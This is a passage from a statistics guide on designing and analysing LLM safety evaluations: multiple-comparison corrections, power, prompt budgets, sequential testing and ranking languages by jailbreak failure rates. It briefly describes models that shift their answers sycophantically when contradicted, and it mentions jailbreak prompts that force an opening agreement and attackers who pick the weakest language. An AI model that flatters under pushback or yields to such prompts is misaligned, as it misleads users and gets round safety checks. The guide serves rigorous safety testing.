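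Mandujano Reyes then compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a knowledge and reasoning test. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Of the 15 pairwise differences, 5 were significant without correction, and 3 of those remained significant under both Bonferroni's and Holm's methods. The other two had p-values of 0.009 and 0.010, which would look convincing in a single comparison. The published p-values imply that the Benjamini-Hochberg method would keep all five. Under a different but equally reasonable statistical model of the same data, one of the three remaining differences had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033.

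Large samples don't remove the problem when the differences are small. *evalci* includes a case study of nine models on MMLU, an older knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Ranking them involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After Holm's correction, 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The analysis had to treat the models as separate samples because their answers to individual questions weren't public. A paired analysis would probably find more of the gaps significant.

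Arawjo compared eleven strategies, including no correction, in simulated small evaluations. The *Romano-Wolf* method performed best with at least 30 items. It resamples the data to find how large the biggest test statistic would be by chance, accepts the largest gap as significant if it passes that threshold, and repeats the process with the remaining gaps. But it could raise too many false alarms if any group had fewer than five cases of the rarer outcome. This is true of most safety tests of recent models and of LSR, where English has one non-refusal.

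For such data, and for samples under 30, Arawjo recommends *Shaffer's method*, a refinement of Holm's for comparing every pair. It uses the fact that if A equals B and B equals C, then A must equal C. When every comparison is with one baseline, no comparison follows from the others, so Shaffer's method is identical to Holm's. Holm's method with exact p-values is therefore the best default for a safety table with few failures.

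Resampling methods can need adjustment themselves, even with more data. *Mind the Cap* (2026), a study of multilingual reasoning, resampled 250 mathematics questions to find the largest gap across languages. A calibration check showed slightly too many very small p-values, so the study multiplied every p-value in its main family by 1.3 before applying Holm's method.

### Which comparisons belong to the family

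Every correction depends on the number of comparisons in the family, which researchers often have some freedom to choose. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. The researchers split 190 harmful requests into the instruction (such as "write a script") and the harmful content, and translated one part or the other into Chinese or Spanish. In three of four comparisons on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, the model refused about 5.3 percentage points more often when the instruction was the translated part. The exact paired p-values were 0.013, 0.013 and 0.021.

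When Zhou and colleagues applied Holm's method to their six planned tests, the adjusted p-value for each of the three gaps was 0.065. Over all 46 tests in the analysis, the adjusted p-values were at least 0.41. With the Benjamini-Hochberg method over the same 46 tests, two of the gaps were significant, at 0.037, and the third was not, at 0.0515. A team that wanted a positive result could have justified choosing the method that gave one. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by fixing the six tests before collecting the main data, and they report that none of the three gaps passed. By contrast, Mistral Small 4's 13.7-point difference in Spanish, where prompts split 28 to 2, remained significant in a wider family of twelve tests.

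Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues (2026), in *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing*, propose that medical researchers correct for multiple tests if, and only if, they emphasize some results more because the p-values are small. The family is then the set of tests from which they selected those results. If a safety report names whichever of 20 languages has the strongest evidence of a gap, the family is the tests of all 20. If it gives separate headlines to the worst language and the worst encoding, there are two families, one for languages and one for encodings. An old jailbreak included only to check that the test works belongs to neither, because nobody will present its success as a discovery.

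This rule also answers the argument in *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* that separate claims need no correction. Hoffmann and colleagues imagine a company that tests three doses of a drug, finds that only the third works and proposes to sell that one. The company could say that it made three separate claims, but it acted on the third because of its p-value. Likewise, a developer that retrains its model only in the language with the significant gap has selected that language, even if the report lists all 20 neutrally. The rule's authors acknowledge its weaknesses. Emphasis is a matter of judgment, researchers can convince themselves that they always meant to focus on one result, and readers make their own selections. The rule's authors suggest publishing both unadjusted and adjusted p-values.

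Two other practices make the family harder to manipulate. *MoE--LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) corrects over all 28 pairs of the systems it compares, although its tables highlight only the seven comparisons with the original model, so the size of the family can't depend on which systems performed best. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) states that its family of eight tests was fixed after the results were available, which lets readers discount those tests' results.

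Splitting a study's tests into smaller families makes each correction milder but allows more false alarms overall. The study with 2,496 tests corrected within 16 families of 156. If no true differences existed and the families were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 56%. Bonás and colleagues similarly apply Holm's method to four languages separately under each of two system prompts. Correcting within families is reasonable when readers will look at each family separately, but not if a summary then highlights the most striking result across all of them.

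With the Benjamini-Hochberg method, adding comparisons can also make the test easier to pass. Suppose a team tests 5 languages alongside 15 encodings that are already known to break the model. The encodings all produce tiny p-values, so the language with the lowest p-value ranks 16th and needs a p-value of at most 0.04 (0.05 × 16/20) to pass. If the team tested only the five languages, that language would need 0.01 or lower, assuming no other language passed. The false discovery rate over all 20 comparisons is still controlled, but any false alarms will be among the languages, which the team wanted to learn about.

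### The case against correcting

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued that "no adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons", a position that *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing* calls extreme. According to *A comprehensive review of methodologies and application to use the real-world data*, Rothman objected to the "universal null hypothesis", the assumption that chance explains every finding, because science presumes that nature follows discoverable laws. Corrections guard against this unlikely case but make real effects easier to miss.

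Rothman is right that a model's failure rates in English and Swahili are unlikely to be exactly equal. But they can be close enough that noise determines which language looks worst, and a developer who trusts the uncorrected table may then work on the wrong one. A stronger objection is that correction reduces power. That is a reason to name a small family of comparisons in advance and collect more data on it, but the smallest of 20 p-values still can't be interpreted like the p-value from a single planned comparison.

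Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, reject the framework of false alarms and prefer *partial pooling*, which estimates all conditions in one model and pulls the noisy rates toward each other. Like a correction, partial pooling guards against overreacting to extreme results, so their argument does not justify taking uncorrected p-values at face value.

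Some researchers choose not to correct for multiple comparisons. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, had six models judge whether hotel reviews were truthful, then contradicted each answer and asked the model to reconsider. All six became more likely to call a review truthful, and the change was significant for five. Jittham gave three reasons for not correcting: the main hypothesis was tested once, on all models pooled; the tests of individual models were exploratory; and the paper reports effect sizes and intervals throughout.

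The first reason justifies leaving the pooled claim uncorrected. (The paper gives the pooled shift as 12.8 points, though the six models' shifts average 11.2.) The second holds only if nobody relies on the individual results, but the paper itself does so when it cites significant results in "5 of 6" models as evidence of a consistent pattern. Applied to the published p-values, Bonferroni's method would leave two of the six results significant, Holm's four and Benjamini-Hochberg's five. The third reason has some merit because confidence intervals help readers judge the size of each effect, but ordinary 95% intervals don't adjust for the number of comparisons either.

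Practice in medicine is divided too. *Approaches to multiplicity in publicly funded pragmatic randomised controlled trials* surveyed 27 British clinical trials units about trials that count as successful if a treatment improves any one of several main outcomes. The methodological literature recommends considering a correction in such trials, but only 16 units said they would. Of 20 published trials of this kind, 7 had made a correction.

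### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Greenland and Hofman (2019) argue in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism* that the disagreement is about the consequences of each kind of error. In safety testing, a false alarm about Swahili leads to some extra testing, and perhaps to training that makes the model refuse harmless Swahili requests, while a miss lets anyone get harmful help in that language. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Mortality in Italy*, which discusses the same question, compares such cases to an airport metal detector, where a stricter threshold for sounding the alarm would be counterproductive.

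Even without a correction, the coin-toss test can miss an unsafe language in most evaluations. Suppose the true failure rate is 2% in English and 19 other languages and 8% in one more. With 100 prompts per language, the test detects the unsafe language about 6% of the time using Bonferroni's threshold and 36% of the time without a correction.

Screening followed by confirmation works much better. In the first round, the team uses the 100 prompts per language to select every language with at least 5 failures for follow-up, without claiming that any of them is unsafe. This rule selects the language with the 8% rate 91% of the time and, on average, one of the 19 others by chance. In the second round, the team tests the selected languages on new prompts and corrects only for the number selected. With two languages, the significance threshold is 0.025 for each. If the team uses 400 new prompts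 in English and in each selected language, the second round detects the 8% rate about 95% of the time, and the two rounds together detect it roughly 86% of the time.

The second round takes about 1,200 more answers. Spreading them evenly over all 21 languages would have added only 57 to each. The second round must use new prompts for English too, because an unusually low English count in the first round would otherwise make every selected language look worse again. If the team reused or pooled the first-round answers, the correction would have to cover all 20 non-English languages.

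A team can also set thresholds according to how much harm a missed problem or a false alarm would do. Bonferroni's method lets the team divide the 5% family-wise error rate unequally among the comparisons, as long as it sets the shares in advance. Three widely spoken languages could receive 1% each, with the other 17 sharing the remaining 2%. Or the team could accept a family-wise error rate of 10% or 20% in the first round, when the only consequence of a false alarm is more testing.

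The screening rule still misses an 8% failure rate 9% of the time, and passing the screen doesn't show that a language is safe. With 4 failures in 100 prompts, the true failure rate could be nearly 10%.

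## Choosing how many prompts each condition gets

Before writing any prompts, the team plans the final statistical test. It estimates the baseline failure rate and chooses the smallest difference in failure rate worth detecting, the significance level after correction for multiple comparisons, and the power it wants. These values determine how many prompts each condition needs.

The smallest gap worth detecting depends on what the team would do about it. If a team expects a 2% failure rate in English, and would retrain its model for a language with a 6% rate but not for one with 3%, the gap to plan for is 4 percentage points. The baseline rate can come from a pilot or an earlier model. If neither exists, the team can repeat the calculation for several plausible rates.

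### From the test to the sample size

With two independent samples of n prompts and true failure rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n).

A test at the 5% level declares a gap real when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured one would fall below the threshold half the time, so the power would be only 50%. To clear the threshold 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its center. The true gap, δ, must therefore equal (1.96 + 0.84) × SE. Solving for n gives

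n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / δ².

Detecting a difference between rates of 2% and 6% takes 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0564)/0.0016, or about 373 prompts per condition. If the team divides the 5% significance level by 20 to correct for multiple comparisons, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 3.02 and the number of prompts nearly doubles, to about 710 per condition.

The formula uses a bell-curve approximation, and exact tests need somewhat more prompts than it gives. With 373 prompts, the coin-toss test has a power of about 75% instead of 80%. Adding 2/δ prompts, here 50, roughly makes up the difference.

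The table turns the formula around and gives the smallest gap, in percentage points, that a sample can detect with 80% power.

| Prompts per condition | Baseline 2%, one comparison | Baseline 2%, 20 comparisons | Baseline 20%, one comparison | Baseline 20%, 20 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.3 | 25.6 | 25.3 | 34.9 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 15.7 | 17.6 | 24.7 |
| 300 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 9.8 | 13.8 |
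| 1,000 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 7.3 |

The figures for 50 and 100 prompts are slightly optimistic when failures are rare. For 100 prompts and one comparison, the table gives a detectable rate of about 12% in the second language, but the coin-toss test required around 13%.

When the baseline failure rate is low, the smallest detectable gap is smaller in percentage points but larger as a multiple of the baseline. With 300 prompts per language and 20 comparisons, if the English failure rate is 2%, another language must fail more than four times as often for the difference to be detectable. If the English rate is 20%, failing less than twice as often is enough.

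### Planning a paired comparison

When both languages use the same requests, the sample size depends on the share of prompts that fail in exactly one of them. If that share is d, the formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ².

For the same rates of 2% and 6%, d can vary considerably:

| Overlap between the failures | Share failing in exactly one language | Prompts, one comparison | Prompts, 20 comparisons |
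|---|---|---|---|
| No more than chance | 7.8% | 373 | 710 |
| Half the English failures recur | 6% | 287 | 546 |
| Every English failure recurs | 4% | 189 | 359 |

The savings can be larger in ordinary benchmarks. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) applied both formulas to 40 comparisons between open models and found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. When Kotawala drew samples of the size the paired formula prescribed for three pairs of models, McNemar's test detected the difference about 80% to 83% of the time.

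A team rarely knows d in advance. If it has no pilot data, it should plan for the first row and not count on any overlap.

Repeated answers can go into the same calculation. Miller gives a version for K_A answers to each question from one model and K_B from another:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two long-run scores, and the σ² terms are the within-question variances. In a comparison of two languages, A and B are the language conditions instead of the models. In Miller's worked example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. The example uses 1/9 for ω², which repeats the error about the benefit of pairing. Under the stated assumptions, ω² is 1/12 and the required number of questions is about 727. The example assumes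 scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, so neither figure is a guide for a test with a 2% failure rate.

### Checking the plan by simulation

Formulas are least reliable when a design has few failures, unequal samples or an exact test, but a simulation can handle all of these. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, brought this approach to language research, which had largely ignored power. The method has four steps:

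1. Write down the assumed truth, such as failure rates of 2% and 6% and the share of prompts that fail in both languages.
2. Generate an artificial dataset of the planned size from those assumptions.
3. Run the planned test on it, including any correction.
4. Repeat thousands of times and count how often the test finds a significant gap in the right direction.

Card and colleagues also estimated how large a gain existing test sets could detect. On MRPC, a paraphrase test with 1,725 items, accuracy had to rise by 1.62 points for a comparison to have 80% power, but papers claiming progress on it reported an average gain of 0.63 points. Card and colleagues predicted that only 46% of the published improvements they examined had adequate power.

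Software has since made the calculation easier. *evalci* has a function that does it for two failure rates and can use simulation when items are correlated, though its documentation describes the correlation setting as only indicative.

### Kaur's audit of eight test suites

In July 2026, Kaur audited eight safety suites, including HarmBench and AdvBench, whose power of about 20% came up earlier. For each suite, Kaur simulated 8,000 comparisons between a model with a 1% harm rate and a newer one with a 0.5% rate, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. To reach 80% power, the one-sided test would need 3,679 prompts per model. A two-sided test would need about 4,670, which matches the result of the two-rate formula, and correcting for 20 comparisons would raise that to nearly 8,900.

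These percentages describe sample sizes at an assumed harm rate and don't measure the quality of the suites. The 250 XSTest prompts are safe ones that measure needless refusals, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. At a harm rate of 8%, four of the eight suites had adequate power to detect a drop to 4%.

The calculation also treats the two models' results as independent, although both models would normally answer the same prompts. If the newer model failed only on prompts that the older one also failed, the paired formula would require about 1,560 prompts instead of 4,670. Even this best case requires three times as many prompts as AdvBench contains.

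### How much a clean result is worth

A test can be too small to compare two models and still say something useful about one of them. Kaur measures this with a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. For no failures in n prompts, with candidate rates of 1% and 0.5%, it is

(0.99/0.995)ⁿ.

With AdvBench's 520 prompts the ratio is 0.073, so a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. Someone who considered the two rates equally plausible beforehand should give 14 to 1 odds on the lower one. If the two rates are instead 0.05% and 0.1%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate, which is hardly any evidence for it.

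The table gives Kaur's figures for how many prompts must be run without a failure to shift the odds towards the lower rate by a given factor.

| Shift in the odds | 1% against 0.5% | 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.01% against 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The required shift depends on how bad each mistake is. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the bottom row applies.

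Whether a single failure favors the higher or lower of two candidate failure rates depends on the rates being compared. In 520 prompts, a rate of 1% would produce about five failures on average and a rate of 0.5% between two and three, so seeing just one favors the lower rate by a factor of about 7. If the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure instead favors the higher rate by a factor of 1.5.

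Kaur stresses that all these figures assume independent trials. If the 520 prompts came in families of 25 paraphrases with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would carry about as much information as 153 independent prompts. The clean result would then shift the odds by a factor of roughly 2 instead of 14. Kaur calls this conversion a rough approximation and prefers to model the clustering directly. The same adjustment applies to planning a comparison, where 373 independent prompts would become about 709 if they came in families of ten with the same correlation.

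Anthropic's Claude 2 model card, which Kaur discusses, uses the prompt as its unit of analysis. It reports harmful responses for 4 of 328 prompts, which gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the failure rate per response, which is closer to what a user would experience.

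The same problem arises with expert attackers. An attacker who sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's count. One such trial can still be very informative. If an attacker would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, a failed attack multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 9. But those two percentages are hard to know, because estimating them requires trying the attack on models whose safety is already known.

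Stronger attacks can also reduce the number of prompts needed to compare languages. If a jailbreak raises the failure rates from 2% and 6% to 10% and 30%, the unpaired sample falls from 373 prompts to 59. The result then applies only to requests that include the jailbreak, and a jailbreak that works equally well in every language would hide the gap. For very rare outputs, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer samples than querying the model repeatedly, but the evaluator must first build an unsafe version of the model.

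### Dividing a fixed budget

Most teams start with a budget, which they can spend on more languages, more prompts or more answers to each prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows that one answer per prompt is the best choice if new prompts cost nothing extra, but the cost of translation can change that.

The next table compares six ways to allocate 6,300 answers. It assumes the model fails half the time on 1 English prompt in 25, and in a weaker language fails half the time on those prompts and some others. The gaps are those a paired comparison would detect with 80% power, using a significance level of 5% divided by the number of languages.

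| Languages besides English | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Translations | Smallest detectable gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 300 | 1 | 6,000 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 100 | 3 | 2,000 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 60 | 5 | 1,200 | 12.6 |
| 6 | 900 | 1 | 5,400 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 300 | 3 | 1,800 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 100 | 9 | 600 | 6.4 |

Testing 6 languages with nine answers to each of 100 prompts detects almost the same gap as testing 20 languages with 300 prompts, and needs a tenth of the translations. But the other 14 languages go untested, and an attacker could use one of them. Where translation is the main expense, a third answer to each prompt is usually worth collecting. With one answer to each of 100 prompts in 20 languages, the smallest detectable gap would be about 14.8 points, and two more answers per prompt would cut it to 9.6.

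The benefit of repetition depends heavily on how the failures are spread. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, describes a model that Žatuchin fitted, in which going from 1 answer to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365, because almost all the noise came from other sources. Messing found that the choice of questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in results on MMLU. The best plan there was to add questions until they ran out and then vary the wording of the instructions, while repeating each call three times was a poor use of the budget.

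If the claim covers only a fixed list of N₀ prompts and the team samples M of them at random, *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) multiplies the between-prompt part of the variance by 1 − M/N₀. That part is zero once the team has used the whole list, so any money left should go to repeated answers.

An evaluation needn't spread its answers evenly across tasks either. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, developed a method for choosing which tasks to repeat. On a programming benchmark with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, it produced confidence intervals a median of 30.6% narrower than uniform random sampling did. If widths shrink with the square root of the sample size, uniform sampling would need about twice as many outputs to match that.

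### Giving the baseline more

The English result enters every comparison, so an unlucky English sample distorts all 20 gaps at once. When the conditions use separate prompts, this is a reason to give English a larger sample. Suppose English gets n₀ prompts and each of m other languages gets n. If every language has the same variance per prompt, the variance of each gap is proportional to 1/n₀ + 1/n, and for a fixed total it is smallest when

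n₀ = √m × n.

When 20 other languages are each compared with English, English should get about 4.5 times as many prompts as each of the others. With 2,100 answers in total, that means roughly 384 for English and 86 for each other language, instead of 100 for each. This reduces the standard error of each difference from English by about 16%. An equal split would need about 2,950 answers to reach the same precision.

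The ideal ratio is lower if English is the safest language, because a 2% failure rate varies less from sample to sample than a 6% rate. If English had a 2% rate and the other 20 languages each had a 6% rate, the ratio would be about 2.6.

In a paired design, extra English prompts add little to the comparisons because they have no translated counterparts. Extra answers to the existing English prompts help, and they need no translation. In the earlier example, 1 prompt in 25 fails half the time in both languages. Collecting five English answers per prompt instead of one adds 400 answers and cuts the standard error of every gap from 1.41 to 1.10 points.

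### Why significant gaps from small samples are too large

Besides missing gaps, a small evaluation with low power usually overestimates the size of any gap it finds significant, because only an overestimate could have passed the threshold. Gelman and Carlin (2014) named two kinds of error in such results in *Beyond Power Calculations*. The *type M error*, for magnitude, is the factor by which significant results exaggerate the true effect on average. The *type S error*, for sign, is the probability that a significant result points in the wrong direction.

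A team can see the effect by repeatedly simulating an evaluation with 100 prompts per language and true failure rates of 2% in English and 5% in Swahili. It applies the coin-toss test at the 5% level to each run and keeps only the significant results. Exact calculations show that, in the long run, about 9% of runs are significant. The average gap in those runs is 7.6 points, two and a half times the true gap of 3. About 1 in 800 significant results wrongly shows a higher failure rate in English.

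The smallest gap that can be statistically significant on this test is 6 points, with no English failures and 6 Swahili ones. If the true gap is 3 points, any significant result will therefore overstate its size by at least a factor of two.

Stricter thresholds make the exaggeration worse. If the team divides the 5% level by 20, only 0.4% of runs are significant, and their average gap is 10.8 points. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved that, for estimates that follow a bell curve, the exaggeration grows as the threshold gets stricter and as power falls. Their formula gives an exaggeration factor of about 1.4 for the Swahili example with 300 prompts per language and 1.03 with 1,000. They also showed that when power is below 50%, the 95% intervals of significant results contain the true value less than 95% of the time.

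Wrong signs are rare in the example because the true gap, though hard to detect, isn't tiny compared with the noise. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) recounts another example, from Gelman and Carlin, in which power was only 6%. Significant results in that example overstated the true effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% had the wrong sign.

Some of the exaggeration would remain even if nobody discarded the non-significant results, because the type M error compares absolute sizes and noise makes the average absolute size too large. *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* gives an example with 10% power in which the exaggeration factor is about 3.5 for significant results and 1.4 for all results. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the two measures help neither in designing studies nor in interpreting them, and recommends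 testing whether an effect exceeds a minimum size that matters. That is sensible advice for a planned comparison, but the type M error is still a useful warning for a reader of a published safety table who has to judge a significant gap from a small sample.

An exaggerated gap can also make the next study too small. If the team takes the 7.6-point gap at face value and plans a follow-up to detect it, the two-rate formula gives 145 prompts per language. If the true gap is 3 points, that follow-up has only about a 29% chance of detecting it, and a failure to do so may look like proof that the first result was a fluke. The correct sample is about 586 prompts per language. A team should plan a follow-up around the smallest gap that matters to it, which doesn't depend on the first round's results.

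### Adding answers where uncertainty remains

A *sequential* evaluation decides what to ask next from the answers so far. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, designed one for a fixed set of prompts. Their target is the number of prompts on which the model behaves as desired more often than some threshold, such as refusing at least 95% of the time. The method works as follows:

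1. Give each prompt a Beta prior for its refusal probability.
2. For every prompt, calculate how much one more answer would be expected to reduce the uncertainty about the target number.
3. Send the prompt with the largest expected reduction, and label the answer.
4. Update that prompt's distribution and return to step 2.

In the refusal experiment, Kher and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Each prompt told the model to open its reply with a sentence of agreement. They collected at least 100 answers to every prompt, then used these saved answers to replay the evaluation many times, comparing their method with one that went through the prompts in order.

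With the threshold at 95%, the method needed no fewer answers than going through the prompts in order. The model refused almost all the prompts almost every time, and it takes many answers to tell a refusal probability of 99% from one of 94%. Under a uniform prior, a prompt needs 58 refusals in a row before there is a 95% probability that its refusal rate exceeds 95%. Because nearly every prompt needed many answers, no prompt was a much better choice to sample next than another. For a threshold of 80%, 13 refusals in a row are enough, so the method could soon stop sampling the safe prompts and sample the uncertain ones instead. At thresholds from 50% to 80%, it needed 54% to 84% fewer answers than going through them in order.

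That is a mixed result for safety testing, where the high thresholds matter most. The repeated answers did reveal a probable weakness that a single pass would have missed. With 90% probability, at least one harmful prompt had a refusal rate below 2%, so an attacker using it would succeed on almost every attempt.

The method's estimates cover only these 100 prompts, not others an attacker might write. To compare two systems, Kher and colleagues recommend choosing each prompt for both systems at once, so that both answer it equally often. In a simulation with 50 prompts and only 25 answers per system, this rule picked the better system 84% of the time, compared with 73% for going through the prompts in order. A comparison of two languages could use the same rule.

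### Why a team can't just stop at significance

Stopping as soon as the result looks significant is different from choosing the next prompt based on earlier answers, and it raises the false alarm rate. Suppose a model is equally safe in English and Swahili, and a team checks the p-value after every 100 prompts, planning to stop once it falls below 0.05. Each check is another chance for noise to push the p-value below 0.05. In large samples, the probability of a false alarm is about 14% after five checks and 19% after ten, and it approaches 100% if the team keeps checking indefinitely. The final p-value looks the same as one from a planned sample, so a reader can't detect the problem without knowing when the team checked.

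The simplest remedy is to fix the sample and the analysis in advance. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of how a method for running models more cheaply affects their safety, did this for a final set of 889 harmful requests. It fixed its analysis script before generating any responses to them, and published a digital fingerprint of the script so readers could check for later changes.

If the team wants to be able to stop early, it can plan a few checks and split the allowed false positive rate among them. With five checks, a threshold of 0.01 at each keeps the total rate at 5% or below. That threshold is then divided by the number of languages, so with 20 languages each check would need a p-value below 0.0005.

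A *confidence sequence* allows any number of checks. It is a series of intervals, one after each answer, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version that spends a smaller share of the 5% on each successive answer. After n answers, the interval is the measured rate plus or minus

√(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)), where δₙ = 0.05 × 6/(π²n²).

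The shares δₙ add up to 5%, however long the team continues. But the intervals are wide, at plus or minus 26 percentage points after 100 answers and 9.5 after 1,000. To show that a failure rate is below 5%, a team using this formula would need about 4,200 answers without a failure, compared with 59 in an exact test with a fixed sample size. The intervals have to be wide enough for failure rates near 50%, where results vary most, and they don't get narrower when failures are rare.

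Better sequences exist. In Kotawala's analysis of a benchmark with 12,032 questions, allowing for continuous checking multiplied the required sample size by 2.15. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses predictions based on older models' results to choose which questions to ask, and its interval stays valid even if those predictions are wrong.

Kher and colleagues' distributions remain correct, given the prior and the model, whichever prompts the method selects and whenever it stops, but this doesn't limit false alarms to 5%. A team that stops once there is a 95% probability that Swahili is worse will sometimes stop because of noise, and the more often it checks the results, the more often this will happen. To promise a particular false-alarm rate, the team should simulate the whole procedure, including the stopping rule, with no true gap between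 the languages.

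## Naming the worst condition and estimating all conditions together

The highest failure rate in a table usually overstates that condition's true rate, even if nobody has run a significance test. A team can limit what it claims about the worst condition, or estimate all the rates in one model that pulls extreme values towards the average.

### The highest of twenty rates

Suppose a model fails on exactly 3% of harmful requests in each of 20 languages, and a team sends 100 prompts in each. If failures in different languages are unrelated, the highest measured rate is 6% or more 81% of the time, and it averages 6.5%. The lowest rate misleads too. Each language has a 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%, chance of showing no failures at all, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − 0.952²⁰, or 62%. The coin-toss test gives a p-value of 0.03 for a split of 6 against 0, so the top and bottom rows of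 such a table can easily look "significantly different". (The rates will spread less if the languages share prompts and tend to fail on the same ones.)

If the team then retests the worst language on 100 new prompts, it should expect three failures. The new count will be lower than the old one 92% of the time. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Because of it, a developer who adds safety training in the worst language and sees the rate fall from 6.5% to 3% may have changed nothing. To measure the training's effect, the developer has to run both the old and new versions of the model on the new prompts.

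When languages really differ, part of the worst one's measured gap is real. In *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem*, Gelman (2016) simulated a million comparisons in which the typical true effect was half the size of the noise. Estimates that passed the usual significance threshold averaged 2.45 standard errors, while their true effects averaged 0.56. When the typical true effect was as large as the noise, the averages were 2.64 and 1.34.

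### When any language will do

Because an attacker can choose the language, some evaluations report the share of requests that get harmful help in at least one condition. If each of k languages fails with probability p, independently of the others, that share is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At a failure rate of 3% per language, this gives 14% for 5 languages and 46% for 20. The combined rate cannot fall as a team adds languages, so a study with 20 languages will tend to report a higher one than a study with 5, even for the same model.

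How fast it rises depends on how the failures are spread over the requests. The table gives calculated rates for four models that all fail on 3% of prompts in every language.

| Which requests fail | 1 language | 5 languages | 20 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request fails 3% of the time | 3% | 14% | 46% |
| 1 request in 10 fails 30% of the time | 3% | 8% | 10% |
| 6 in 100 fail half the time | 3% | 6% | 6% |
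| 3 in 100 always fail | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Putting an average failure rate into the formula therefore overstates the danger unless all requests are equally likely to fail. It is better to count the requests that failed in at least one language. Each request then gives a single yes or no, so the Wilson interval applies. If 12 of 100 requests did, the interval is 7.0% to 19.8%.

To compare studies that used different numbers of languages, a team can also scale its result down. If a request failed in c of n languages, the chance that a random choice of k of those languages includes at least one failure is

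1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A request that failed in 2 of 20 languages has a 45% chance of failing in at least one of 5. The team averages this over all requests.

Research on AI agents uses the same quantities. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. If a "pass" is a safe answer, the any-language failure rate is 1 minus pass^k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives uncertainty estimates for both measures that separate the randomness of repeated runs from differences between tasks.

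An any-language rate fairly describes what a persistent attacker can get, but it provides little evidence about the effect of language. In the first row of the table, someone who asked 20 times in English would also get help with 46% of the requests. To attribute the rate to translation, a team would need 20 English answers to each prompt for comparison.

### Which ranks the data allow

A ranking needs an interval just as a rate does. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe a software package that calculates intervals for ranks, which they illustrate with the PISA ranking of countries by students' test scores. One version is exact for counts, and it uses tools that have already come up:

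1. For every pair of languages, run a one-sided coin-toss test in each direction.
2. Apply Holm's method to all these tests together.
3. For each language, count the languages that are significantly worse and those that are significantly safer.
4. The best-supported range of ranks runs from the number of worse languages plus one to the total number of languages minus the number of safer ones.

Suppose a model is tested on 100 prompts in each of 20 languages and fails on 20 in Swahili, 7 in Hindi, 6 in Telugu and one or two in each of the other 17. Comparing every pair in both directions takes 380 one-sided tests, so the strictest threshold is 0.05/380, or 0.00013. The p-value for 20 failures against 2 is 0.00006, so Swahili is significantly worse than all 17. It is not significantly worse than Hindi or Telugu, so its rank is between 1 (the worst) and 3.

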